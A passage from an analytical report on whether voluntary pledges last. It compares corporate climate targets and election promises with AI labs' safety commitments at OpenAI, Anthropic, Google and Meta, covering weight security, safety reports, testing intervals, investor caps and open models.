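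Companies met fewer targets in countries that require environmental reporting or put a price on carbon, mainly because more targets disappeared there. Disclosure rules don't make a voluntary target enforceable, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure to succeed may find it less damaging to drop a target quietly than to miss it. Alternatively, companies in other countries may be reporting successes that wouldn't hold up under closer inspection.

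The researchers generally found no significant penalty for missing a target in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals, although announcing one had improved both media sentiment and ratings. In the keep-or-break condition, S was therefore close to zero and R was small, so it is perhaps more surprising that at least six in ten companies met their targets than that the rest didn't. Many probably found the cuts cheap or wanted to make them anyway.

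### Election promises

Political parties keep their pledges about as often as companies with climate targets do. In election research by Thomson and colleagues, governing parties at least partly fulfilled about 56 percent of their pledges to change something. Royed, Naurin and Thomson (2019) likewise conclude in *Party Mandates and Democracy* that governments in most countries act on a majority of their pledges. Both works come from the same group of researchers, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

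The average combines parties with very different amounts of power. British governments, which were all single-party majorities in this sample, at least partly fulfilled 86 percent of their pledges. Parties in coalitions fulfilled a much smaller share. Within a coalition, a party was more likely to fulfill its pledges if it held the office of prime minister.

A company's management is more like a British government than a coalition because it can usually carry out a promise without a rival's consent. This is a reason to think 56 percent might be too low a benchmark for AI labs. A reason to doubt that is that voters can remove a party that breaks its promises every few years, while no comparable group can dismiss a lab's managers for dropping a safety pledge.

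Some promises also come true without help from the people who made them. In Germany, 45 percent of opposition parties' pledges were at least partly fulfilled. Sometimes a governing party had promised the same thing, or any government would have adopted the policy. Similarly, a company may meet its pledge to cut emissions because its electricity supplier switched from coal to gas. High fulfilment rates therefore overstate how much promises constrain the people who make them.

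### Why lists of broken promises mislead

Most people underestimate how many promises politicians keep. In 31 of 33 countries in an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their election promises. One likely reason is that opponents and journalists talk more about broken promises than about kept ones, which soon become ordinary laws. The same thing happens with takeovers, because a factory staying open for five years is not very newsworthy.

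For routine corporate pledges, though, news coverage can overrepresent the pledges that were kept. Jiang and colleagues found coverage of 48 companies that had met their emissions targets, but of only three of the 88 that openly missed theirs and none of the 320 whose targets disappeared. Someone who relied on the news would have found 51 outcomes, 94 percent of them successes.

Companies shape this coverage by choosing what to announce. Twelve put out press releases about meeting their targets, and the media covered all twelve. None put out a release about a failure. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the companies that failed. Only 26 of those companies acknowledged the failure in their reports, including all three whose failures reached the news. Two of the three, FedEx and the food company Kraft Heinz, appeared in headlines about their failures. Over the following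 days, their shares did worse than expected by about 4 and 6 percent respectively, and both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the next year. Two cases can't prove that the headlines caused this, but they suggest that a company may be punished more for admitting a failure than for hiding it.

A list of AI labs' broken promises, even an accurate one, isn't enough to calculate how often their pledges survive. A researcher would have to start with the pledges as the companies first made them and look for the outcome of each one, including outcomes nobody reported.

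The climate study covers only numerical targets with a deadline, and the election research covers only testable promises, so neither shows how vague pledges fare. Pledges may also become vaguer when they become harder to keep. Schneider and Thomson link globalization both to broken election promises and to more ambiguous language from mainstream parties. If companies react to pressure in the same way, the pledges that remain precise enough to study will tend to be the ones that are easier to keep.

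### A starting estimate for AI labs

| Group | Pledges counted | Share kept | What counted as kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover assurances without an enforcer | 3 (WhatsApp, Oculus, Somerdale) | None | The buyer did not plainly contradict its assurance |
| Enforceable takeover undertakings | 2 sets (Arm, Fitbit) | Arm's kept; Fitbit's still running | The company met the terms until they expired |
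| Founding missions | No systematic count | Unknown | No common standard |
| Emissions targets for 2020 | 1,041 companies | 61 percent | The company disclosed that it had met its target |
| Election pledges to change something | 7,792 | 56 percent | Researchers judged the pledge at least partly fulfilled |

Of the pledges other companies make, emissions targets most closely resemble AI labs' safety pledges. In both cases a company makes a voluntary promise, usually measures its own progress, and can change or delete the promise with little risk of a legal penalty. The resemblance is stronger for frontier safety frameworks, which set out fairly specific tests and responses, than for the broad missions labs announced at their founding.

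The climate figures suggest that a lab will keep roughly 50 to 70 percent of its specific pledges once they come due. The lower end is close to the rate in energy and materials, where targets were hardest to meet, and the upper end allows for companies that met their targets without reporting it. The estimate is much less certain than the sample of 1,041 might imply, because it depends on a judgement about how closely lab pledges resemble climate pledges.

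Labs may do worse than that because delaying a model can lose them customers to a competitor within weeks, whereas a company can often meet a climate target through small changes over several years. Many AI pledges also have no deadline, which makes them easier to postpone. But journalists watch AI labs far more closely than they watch most companies' emissions. Jiang and colleagues found that companies with more media coverage of their emissions met more of their targets and let fewer disappear, although such companies may also differ in other ways.

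The range is probably too optimistic for informal assurances in a takeover, which would include those DeepMind's founders obtained from Google if no contract backed them. The buyer has more to gain by breaking its word, and it no longer needs the seller's consent once the sale is complete. The WhatsApp and Oculus cases support this, but nobody has collected enough cases of ordinary takeovers to estimate how often such assurances survive.

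## Do specific, checkable pledges last longer than vague ones?

A pledge is specific if it says what the company will do, how much and by when. It is verifiable if an outsider can see whether the company did it. Halden, the imaginary face-recognition company, might promise to spend 5 percent of its engineers' time testing its software for racial bias. That pledge is specific but not verifiable, because nobody outside Halden can see how the engineers spend their time. A pledge to publish "regular" reports on bias would be less specific but easier to verify, because anyone could see whether a report had appeared, although nobody could prove that it was late.

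Precommitment theory predicts that companies will act on precise pledges more faithfully than on vague ones but will rewrite the precise ones sooner. Precision can improve conduct only if outsiders can observe what the company does. Rewriting depends less on outside observation, because managers know when they are about to miss a target.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the original commitments, which were to apply until regulations covered much the same issues.

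Some of the commitments are fairly specific. Companies promised to limit access to unreleased model weights to staff who needed it for their jobs. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model. Companies also promised red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its dangers, and the text lists the dangers to look for. Other commitments are very loose, such as "empowering trust and safety teams" and protecting children.

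*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded from the text of the eight commitments. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and news reports. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

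The two scorers initially agreed 75.6 percent of the time, and the researchers blamed much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording. In the election research described earlier, coders agreed 93 percent of the time on whether parties had fulfilled their pledges. The tasks differed, but the gap is consistent with vague promises being harder to judge.

Companies scored 53 percent on average, though different versions of the paper's abstract give 52, 53 or 54. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Meta scored 67 percent, and Apple scored lowest with 13. All 16 companies had signed nearly the same text, so its wording can't explain the large differences in their scores. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, was a better predictor. The six members averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged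 41.

The wording could, however, help explain why companies did better on some commitments than on others. They did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but the company scores it reports average 17.) They averaged 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and 92 percent on marking AI-generated images and sound. The last average is inflated because companies that make no such models got the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84 percent.

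The security commitment, one of the more specific ones, came last, probably because outsiders can hardly check it. Companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret, and a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public document. The companies had never promised to publish such evidence, except through the commitment on public reporting. Some of those that scored zero also do little model development, so they have few weights to protect.

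Vague wording sometimes made points easier to earn. Where a commitment was unclear, Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did something that worked against the commitment. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. But vague commitments did not always earn points. Only Google and Inflection earned a point for empowering their safety teams, and no company earned one for helping citizens understand AI.

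The study measures what companies had disclosed at one moment, not whether their pledges lasted. A company could have published a policy, earned its point and dropped the policy a month later. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since many may already have been doing the same things. A company's documents can also look better than its conduct. OpenAI was one of only two companies to earn the point for red-teaming that covered every listed danger, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o, released in 2024, in one week.

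The researchers' main complaint about the text is that none of the eight commitments specifies what would satisfy it, such as how much red-teaming a company must do. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, similarly told Transformer that the commitment to reward people for reporting flaws was worded so loosely that a scheme excluding many of a model's flaws would arguably comply. Google, Microsoft and Meta had schemes that excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.

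Loose wording also lets companies declare their own success. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models, which the separate commitment on public reporting already required. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would prove completion, and that companies report publicly on what they have done.

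### The Gemini 2.5 Pro report

The reporting commitment is the easiest of the eight for an outsider to check, because a report is either public or not. It has no deadline, though, which mattered when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025. Google said the model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins" on standard tests, but it published no model card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model.

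Google had promised this kind of report three times. In the White House commitments, it agreed to publish one for every significant public release more powerful than the models already available, covering safety tests and the model's limitations. According to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, it accepted a similar duty in a G7 code of conduct in October 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations, and to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing the risks.

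The White House text says users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use. That suggests a report should appear at about the same time as the model, but neither this text nor the Seoul text says so.

On April 2, Google told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, a Google product head said that the model had no report because it was an "experimental" release. TIME reported that Google had by then opened the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people. Google published a model card on April 16, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On April 28 it added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests, which found significant but not yet dangerous advances in areas including hacking. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them. A longer technical report seems to have followed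 in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

In August, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of failing to honour its Seoul commitments, in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They were in effect asking Google to make a vague pledge specific by counting a model as deployed once the public can use it, setting a timetable for its safety reports, and naming everyone who tests each model.

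Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. It also told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release, and named three of the other testers. In July, a UK minister had already been asked about Google's compliance. She answered that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, but did not say whether Google had done so (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

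*Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, argues that Google violated "the spirit" of its promise to assess risks before release, which asks companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". But it says Google "explicitly" violated its promise to explain whether governments were involved, because reporters had asked directly and received no answer.

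It is hard to call the late report a breach, since Google published it and had never agreed to a date. By the coding rule used here, Google kept the reporting pledge for this model, though publishing late demanded little of the company and defeated much of the pledge's purpose. In April, Google broke its promise to explain outsiders' involvement by declining to do what the wording required, and answering in August doesn't change that. The lack of a deadline for this promise would be a weak excuse for not answering a direct question.

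Similar promises also left other companies room to delay or skip safety reports. Nolan reported that OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI published one for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, the same delay as Google's. Elon Musk's xAI, which had also signed the Seoul commitments, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had not published a report by the end of August.

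The Seoul text did set a deadline for publishing safety frameworks, requiring each company to release one by the next AI summit, held in France in early 2025. At least ten of the original sixteen signatories appear on METR's list of companies with published frameworks, which may be incomplete. Roughly the same share of companies met their climate targets, but METR compiled its list after the summit, so some of the ten may have published late.

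The date guaranteed only that a document would exist, but the Seoul text also required each framework to set out what the company would do if a model's risks reached its thresholds. Anyone can confirm in a minute that a framework exists, but judging whether it contains everything the company promised requires reading it closely and arguing about its wording.

### Anthropic's three-month rule

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained several numerical rules, including one that required it to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its most recent tests three days late. The policy version that took effect that month extended the interval to six months.

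This case fits both halves of the prediction. Anthropic nearly complied with the rule, missing its three-month deadline by three days, but then doubled the time allowed. A rule to test models "regularly" would not have needed amending, because a three-day delay could not have broken it. The three-month pledge counts as broken under the coding rule, however small the breach, because Anthropic changed the wording afterwards.

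Anthropic argued that the extra days had improved the tests and that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. It could have foreseen when it made the pledge that rushed tests would be worse, but in 2023 hardly anyone had run such tests on a fixed schedule, so it may have had to learn from experience how long good ones take. Careful tests every six months might also protect the public better than rushed tests every three months.

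Anthropic admitted three other shortfalls. It had replaced some of the test tasks named in the policy without amending the policy, which it thought an ambiguous passage might have required. Some tests left out basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. The tests in one area were not designed to show the sixfold safety margin the policy called for, because Anthropic had no way to predict such a margin with confidence. Like Kraft with Cadbury's Somerdale factory, it had made that promise before finding out whether it could keep it. The company judged that none of the shortfalls had posed more than a minimal risk to its models' safety, and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance.

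Outsiders know that Anthropic missed the deadline by three days only because Anthropic told them. The rule was specific, but nobody outside the company could see when the tests had finished. A less candid company could have missed the same deadline by a month without the public finding out, so any count of broken numerical pledges will be unfair to companies that report their own failures.

A rule with numbers in it can still be unclear. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, included a danger threshold based on AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic amended the wording within six weeks to specify the first meaning.

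### Goals that Anthropic is free to miss

The same version introduced a roadmap of safety goals, which GovAI described as detailed but non-binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says the goals may change, but that the company will try not to weaken one simply because it can't achieve it. Most of the goals have a target date, so they show what happens when a company makes specific pledges without binding itself to them.

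Once Anthropic has completed or substantially changed a goal, it moves the goal to an archive, *Previous goals* (2026). By October 19, 2026, the archive held five of the goals the company had set in February.

| Goal set in February 2026 | Target date | Outcome, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Finished on March 29 |
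| Choose and begin one to three experimental security projects | April 1, 2026 | Done by April 2 |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Done by July 8 |
| Check training and models systematically against the principles written for Claude | October 1, 2026 | Retired on October 19, partly done |
| Find jailbreaks in-house at least as well as outside testers do | January 1, 2027 | Finished on October 6, 2026 |

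Anthropic reported meeting two goals within about six weeks of setting them. It had said it was "highly confident" of both, and both were easy to meet, since one required a report and the other only a start. The jailbreak goal was much harder, and the company was only moderately confident of meeting it. Anthropic says its automated system matched or beat the best outside tester in all 24 comparisons.

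One of Anthropic's follow-up security projects was to examine how the company could operate under extreme security. The first phase was due by May 15, but ten days before the deadline, the company postponed it to September 30 so that staff could work on more urgent security improvements. In October, it said it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal but had done little work on physical security, which was part of the plan.

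The retired goal had several parts. Anthropic kept the published principles up to date and reported how well its models followed them, but it did less adversarial testing of its safety arguments than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because those checks had found nothing that its existing reviews missed. In July it had already changed a 90-day limit for updating the published principles so that the limit ran from the deployment of a model trained on new principles, rather than from the internal update.

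Anthropic completed four of five goals, a better record than that of the climate targets, but the comparison is too generous to Anthropic because it chose the goals, judged most of the results itself and set several deadlines only weeks ahead. Outsiders can read the policy proposals but not the internal report on data. The only firm pledge attached to the roadmap was to grade progress publicly, and anyone can check that Anthropic has kept it so far, even when the grades were unflattering.

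### Which pledges companies performed and which they rewrote

There is some evidence that companies keep precise pledges more faithfully than vague ones. When a pledge named a publicly visible act and a deadline, companies usually met the deadline or came close, as with the policy proposals and probably most of the Seoul frameworks. When the act was visible but had no deadline, as with safety reports, companies acted weeks late or, in xAI's case, had still not acted when TIME checked.

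Specific pledges seem to achieve much less when outsiders can't check them. Companies could show little evidence of keeping their fairly specific promises about model weights, and outsiders had no good way to check OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20 percent of its computing power to a safety project. The three-month rule is an exception, because Anthropic followed it closely even though nobody outside could check. But a company that writes such a rule, and then reports missing it by three days, is probably unusually careful to begin with. Nearly all the numerical rules here come from Anthropic, so the effect of the wording is hard to separate from the company's habits.

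Specific promises may also survive because they are easier to keep. Companies can set a date for writing a report much more easily than for making a model safe. Some of the apparent benefit of specificity could therefore come from companies being specific mainly about easier tasks.

Stronger evidence suggests that companies rewrite precise pledges sooner than vague ones. Anthropic relaxed its testing interval after 13 months, postponed a security goal before its deadline, and removed its pause pledge in 2026. The loosely worded White House commitments have kept their original wording. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the companies' commitments.

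Vagueness may not be the only reason the White House text has gone unchanged. Anthropic can amend its own policy whenever it likes, but a company that wanted to change the White House text would have to repudiate a promise it made alongside 15 other companies. It also has little reason to try, since the text has no deadlines or penalties. Google, for example, released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report and didn't need to amend its reporting promise to do so.

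## Do pledges that cost little when made fail sooner?

A pledge's cost when made is what the company gives up on the day it makes the pledge, such as revenue, control of the business, or options. Its cost when due is what the company gives up later by keeping it. Any police orders Halden turns away on the day of its promise are a cost when made, and the $10 million order it would have to refuse years later is a cost when due.

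A pledge can even make a lab money when it is made. Halden, for example, might have no police customers to lose and might win a hospital contract because of its pledge. Precommitment theory predicts that such pledges will fail sooner than ones that were expensive from the start. OpenAI and Meta have made four well-known pledges that cost them little at the time, and they have since weakened or failed to fulfill all four.

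### OpenAI's promise of openness

When it launched in December 2015, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share its "patents (if any)" with the world. It had no patents yet, as the words "if any" suggest, so it gave up nothing by making the promise, much as a lab with no military customers loses no business by banning military work. OpenAI also had no products for a competitor to copy and no immediate need to sell anything, because its donors had committed $1 billion and it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of that in the next few years.

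Openness probably even helped the new lab hire, since researchers build their reputations by publishing. After setting out their goal of widely shared AI and their nonprofit structure, OpenAI's founders wrote that they hoped "this is what matters most to the best in the field". OpenAI kept its promise at first. When it had 60 full-time staff, it described itself as publishing at leading conferences and releasing free software tools.

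Openness became more expensive for OpenAI once it needed outside money. In March 2019 it said it would have to invest billions of dollars, mostly in computing power and staff, and it created a for-profit arm to raise the money. That July, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercializing its technology. According to Fortune (2019), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said the point of licensing some of the company's technology was to pay for the rest of its work. A company can charge much less for a technique it has already published, so each publication could now cost OpenAI licence fees.

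By then, OpenAI had already said in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, so the status of its publishing pledge is "revised". *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally kept their most advanced models closed.

OpenAI gave its safety reason eleven months before it announced the for-profit arm, so that reason is harder to dismiss as an excuse for making money. But OpenAI's founders already knew in 2015 that AI could be dangerous, when they wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society if built or used incorrectly. Their view of how soon that danger would arrive may have changed by 2018.

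Safety doesn't explain why OpenAI weakened its patent promise, because patent offices publish the inventions they protect. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI pledged to use its patents "only" defensively, and only towards parties that do not bring claims against it or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". This is much less than sharing them with the world, and OpenAI would have much of the say over what counts as harm. The original promise therefore also counts as "revised". OpenAI more likely revised it to protect itself in legal disputes, a concern that became relevant only once the company had patents to use.

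### The cap on investors' returns

When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. It also warned that it might "update our implementation as the world changes", which left it room to alter the arrangement.

OpenAI's cap on investor returns cost almost nothing in 2019. TechCrunch pointed out that an investor who put in $10 million would lose nothing to the cap until the investment had returned $1 billion. OpenAI had previously been a nonprofit that could not pay investors any return, so the change loosened its restrictions and let it raise money it could not have raised before.

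Later caps were tighter. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a post on an online forum, OpenAI negotiated them separately with each investor, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was by then in single digits. (Some accounts say that Microsoft also had a cap of 100, but Fortune reported in 2019 that Microsoft was not part of the first round.)

The cap became expensive because OpenAI grew so quickly. If an early investor had bought a stake when OpenAI was worth $3 billion, it would have been worth 100 times as much when the valuation reached $300 billion in March 2025, ignoring any shares OpenAI issued in between. The investor would then have reached the 100-times cap, and any further return would have belonged to the nonprofit. Investors with single-digit caps would have reached their limits much sooner.

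The Economist reported that by 2023 OpenAI had already changed its rules so that the cap would rise over time. Late in 2024, investors put in another $6.6 billion, which would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a structure without caps, according to *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. Keeping the cap would therefore have left OpenAI owing its investors billions. OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, which it negotiated with two state attorneys general, so the pledge's status is "revised". Two months later, the Japanese investor SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment.

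Ebrahim says the restructuring's main goal was to attract investment. That explains the timing well, but mostly because it restates that the cap had become expensive. OpenAI knew in 2019 that it would need billions of dollars, but it may not have foreseen that a single investor would one day supply $41 billion.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, which for AI comes mainly from specialized chips.

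OpenAI did not have to hand over any of the promised fifth of its computing power on the day it made the pledge. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would not grow as the company bought more. Spread evenly over four years, it came to 5 percent of that amount each year. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, the final year's share would have been only about 0.6 percent of what the company then had. OpenAI also benefited immediately, because it used the announcement to recruit researchers.

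*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work, and reported that the team never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI reviewed computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for more between reviews. One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and nearly everything in the fourth.

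That last reading would suit managers with present bias. They could give the chips to a product every quarter and sincerely intend to make up the difference later, and no single quarter's decision would break the promise. With a yearly minimum, they would have had to notice much earlier that they were falling behind.

Five sources said that the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had voted for the firing and never returned to work. The team lost the only member with enough influence to get it more computing power. This fits the idea that pledges fail when the people behind them leave. But another source said that the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. If so, Sutskever's absence only made an existing failure worse.

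OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, about ten months after making the promise, and did not answer Kahn's questions. Leike had resigned a few days earlier, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and Brockman responded by describing an approach that put more weight on testing models under development and less on theoretical methods for controlling future ones. This could explain why OpenAI closed the team, but not why managers had been refusing its requests for months while the promise was still company policy.

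Kahn's sources were anonymous, and Leike confirmed a shortage without giving a figure. OpenAI had also said it expected many teams to contribute to the work, so it could argue that their computing power counted too. The pledge's four years also don't end until July 2027. If the sources are right, though, "lapsed" best describes the pledge, because the computing power never came and OpenAI closed the team without announcing that it was withdrawing the promise.

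### Meta's open models

Meta launched its Llama models in February 2023 and released their weights for anyone to download and modify. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an open letter called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". The letter was more an argument than a promise about particular models, but it counts as a pledge under the loose definition used here because keeping Meta's main model closed would plainly contradict it.

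Giving models away cost Meta little because it made its money from advertising, and may even have been profitable. Nolan wrote that Llama gave Meta influence over outside developers, although rivals earned more by selling access to their models. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported that some skeptics thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the field by giving away a powerful model.

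Meta's net gain from breaking its pledge, G, was probably negative in 2024. Closing Llama would have reduced Meta's influence and brought in little revenue, so Meta had reason to keep its word even if nobody enforced the pledge and it didn't care about its reputation. A pledge like this can be entirely dependable for as long as the business strategy behind it lasts.

In 2025, Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49 percent stake in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI lab. Meta also began to favour closed models that it could charge people to use, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Jewish World Review. In July 2025, a year after his letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", citing the risks of superintelligence (Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). The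 pledge's status is "revised" because Zuckerberg qualified it publicly before Meta acted against it.

Meta's new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026 without its weights. Outside developers could use it only if Meta selected them for a private preview, which Fortune (2026) noted made it even more closed than the models Meta's rivals sold. Meta said it hoped to open future versions. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reported that by July the company was offering developers a newer version and promising "aggressive pricing". Releasing the weights would now cost Meta revenue, because few developers would pay for a model they could download for free.

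In August 2026, Meta partly returned to openness. It released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to do the same for Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model at the time. It kept that promise on October 15, under a licence with limited commercial terms. But three days earlier, according to KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI*, it had launched two new models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it called its most capable yet and offered first to subscribers.

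Meta has given several reasons for these changes. It cited safety when it withheld Muse Spark's weights, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) explains that the version it later released had extra safety training, so safety could account for a six-month delay. Zuckerberg also said Meta could resume open releases because its new lab was up and running, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported, and he argued that America needed open models to compete with Chinese ones.

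Competition from Chinese open models, which had been improving quickly, helps explain why Meta acted in August, but not why it withheld its best models in October, since those would have competed better. Safety concerns might explain that, because a more capable model is more dangerous to release. But Meta's commercial interests fit the whole sequence. Meta released its models openly when it had none to sell, kept them closed when it was preparing to sell them, and then openly released one that two newer models had already overtaken.

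### Pledges that were costly at once

OpenAI's own history contains two pledges that required more of a sacrifice on the day, and they fared very differently.

OpenAI's first pledge was to be a nonprofit. In 2015 it said that it would build value for everyone rather than for shareholders, which meant giving up the option of raising money from investors. It changed course 39 months later, in March 2019, when it created a for-profit arm. This counts against the prediction, because the cap on investor returns that replaced the old restriction required OpenAI to give up much less and lasted twice as long.

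One explanation is that OpenAI had to make the same sacrifice every year. If Halden closes its police sales office, it takes the loss once and then has less to gain from selling to the police. A lab that refuses investors loses their money every year, and loses more as computing power becomes more important. An early cost of this kind doesn't protect the pledge later, because it is only the first instance of a cost that keeps recurring. The sacrifice may also have felt small in 2015, when donors had committed more money than OpenAI expected to need for years.

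The second pledge was that OpenAI's nonprofit would keep control of its for-profit arm. In 2019, every investor and employee had to sign an agreement that the charter came first, even if it cost them some or all of their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI therefore had to raise money from people who would have little say in how it spent the money. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board.

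Nonprofit control has outlasted the cap, even though OpenAI announced both on the same day and to the same investors. The nonprofit still appoints the for-profit company's whole board, though it owns only about a quarter of the stock. The difference in how long the two pledges lasted is the best evidence here that what a pledge costs when made affects its survival, since the two had so much else in common. It isn't conclusive, because the attorneys general who negotiated the restructuring also influenced what survived.

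Control has also been weaker in practice than on paper. When the board used its power to fire Altman in 2023, the staff forced it to reinstate him, and several directors left. Ebrahim adds that all but one of the directors now sit on both boards, so they largely supervise themselves.

### Early cost and later cost

| Pledge | Given up on the day | Outcome | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's openness (December 2015) | Almost nothing | Revised in the 2018 charter | Over 2 years |
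| OpenAI as a nonprofit without investors (December 2015) | Money from investors | Revised in March 2019 | 3 years, 3 months |
| Cap on investors' returns (March 2019) | Almost nothing | Removed in October 2025 | 6 years, 7 months |
| Nonprofit control of OpenAI (March 2019) | The chance to offer investors control | Still stands on paper | Over 7 years so far |
| 20 percent of computing power (July 2023) | Nothing on the day | Team disbanded in May 2024 | 10 months |
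| Meta's open models (July 2024) | Almost nothing | Qualified by Zuckerberg in July 2025 | 1 year |

The initial cost of these pledges explains little about how long they lasted. The four that cost little when made lasted from ten months to more than six years, and one of the two costly ones falls in the middle of that range.

The date on which each pledge first required a sacrifice explains more. The safety team needed chips as soon as it started work, so OpenAI had to act on its promise almost at once. The cap limited investors' returns only after their investment had multiplied many times over, so it was untested for most of its existence. In late 2024, investors made their money conditional on the cap's removal, and it lasted about a year after that. Meta's pledge lasted a year in total, but only weeks after the Scale AI deal in June 2025.

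OpenAI's promise to publish is the exception, because OpenAI weakened it before having investors to satisfy. Either safety concerns came first, or OpenAI's managers already saw they would soon need technology to sell.

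## Do pledges tied to a distant event fail before the event arrives?

Some pledges require nothing from a company until a particular event happens. Two examples are OpenAI's promise to assist a rival close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and Anthropic's pause pledge. When the companies made these pledges, the events that would trigger them seemed years away.

As noted earlier, present bias gives managers no reason to drop a pledge tied to an event that is still distant. If companies abandon these pledges before the event, something else must be the cause.

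### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It promised to stand aside for any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but its example of a typical trigger was a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

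OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a rival that has good values, takes safety seriously, is close to AGI and is ahead of OpenAI. The charter names nobody else to judge whether a rival meets these conditions, so OpenAI must decide. The charter also commits the company to staying at the cutting edge of AI, because OpenAI thought that policy work and safety advocacy alone would achieve too little. The better it does at that, the less likely it is ever to have to stop competing.

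OpenAI would have had much less to give up by standing aside in 2018, when it was a nonprofit without investors. By April 2026, Anthropic was valued at $800 billion, about the same as OpenAI (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). If Anthropic turned out to be the safety-conscious project, OpenAI would have to give up much of a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars to help a competitor of the same size.

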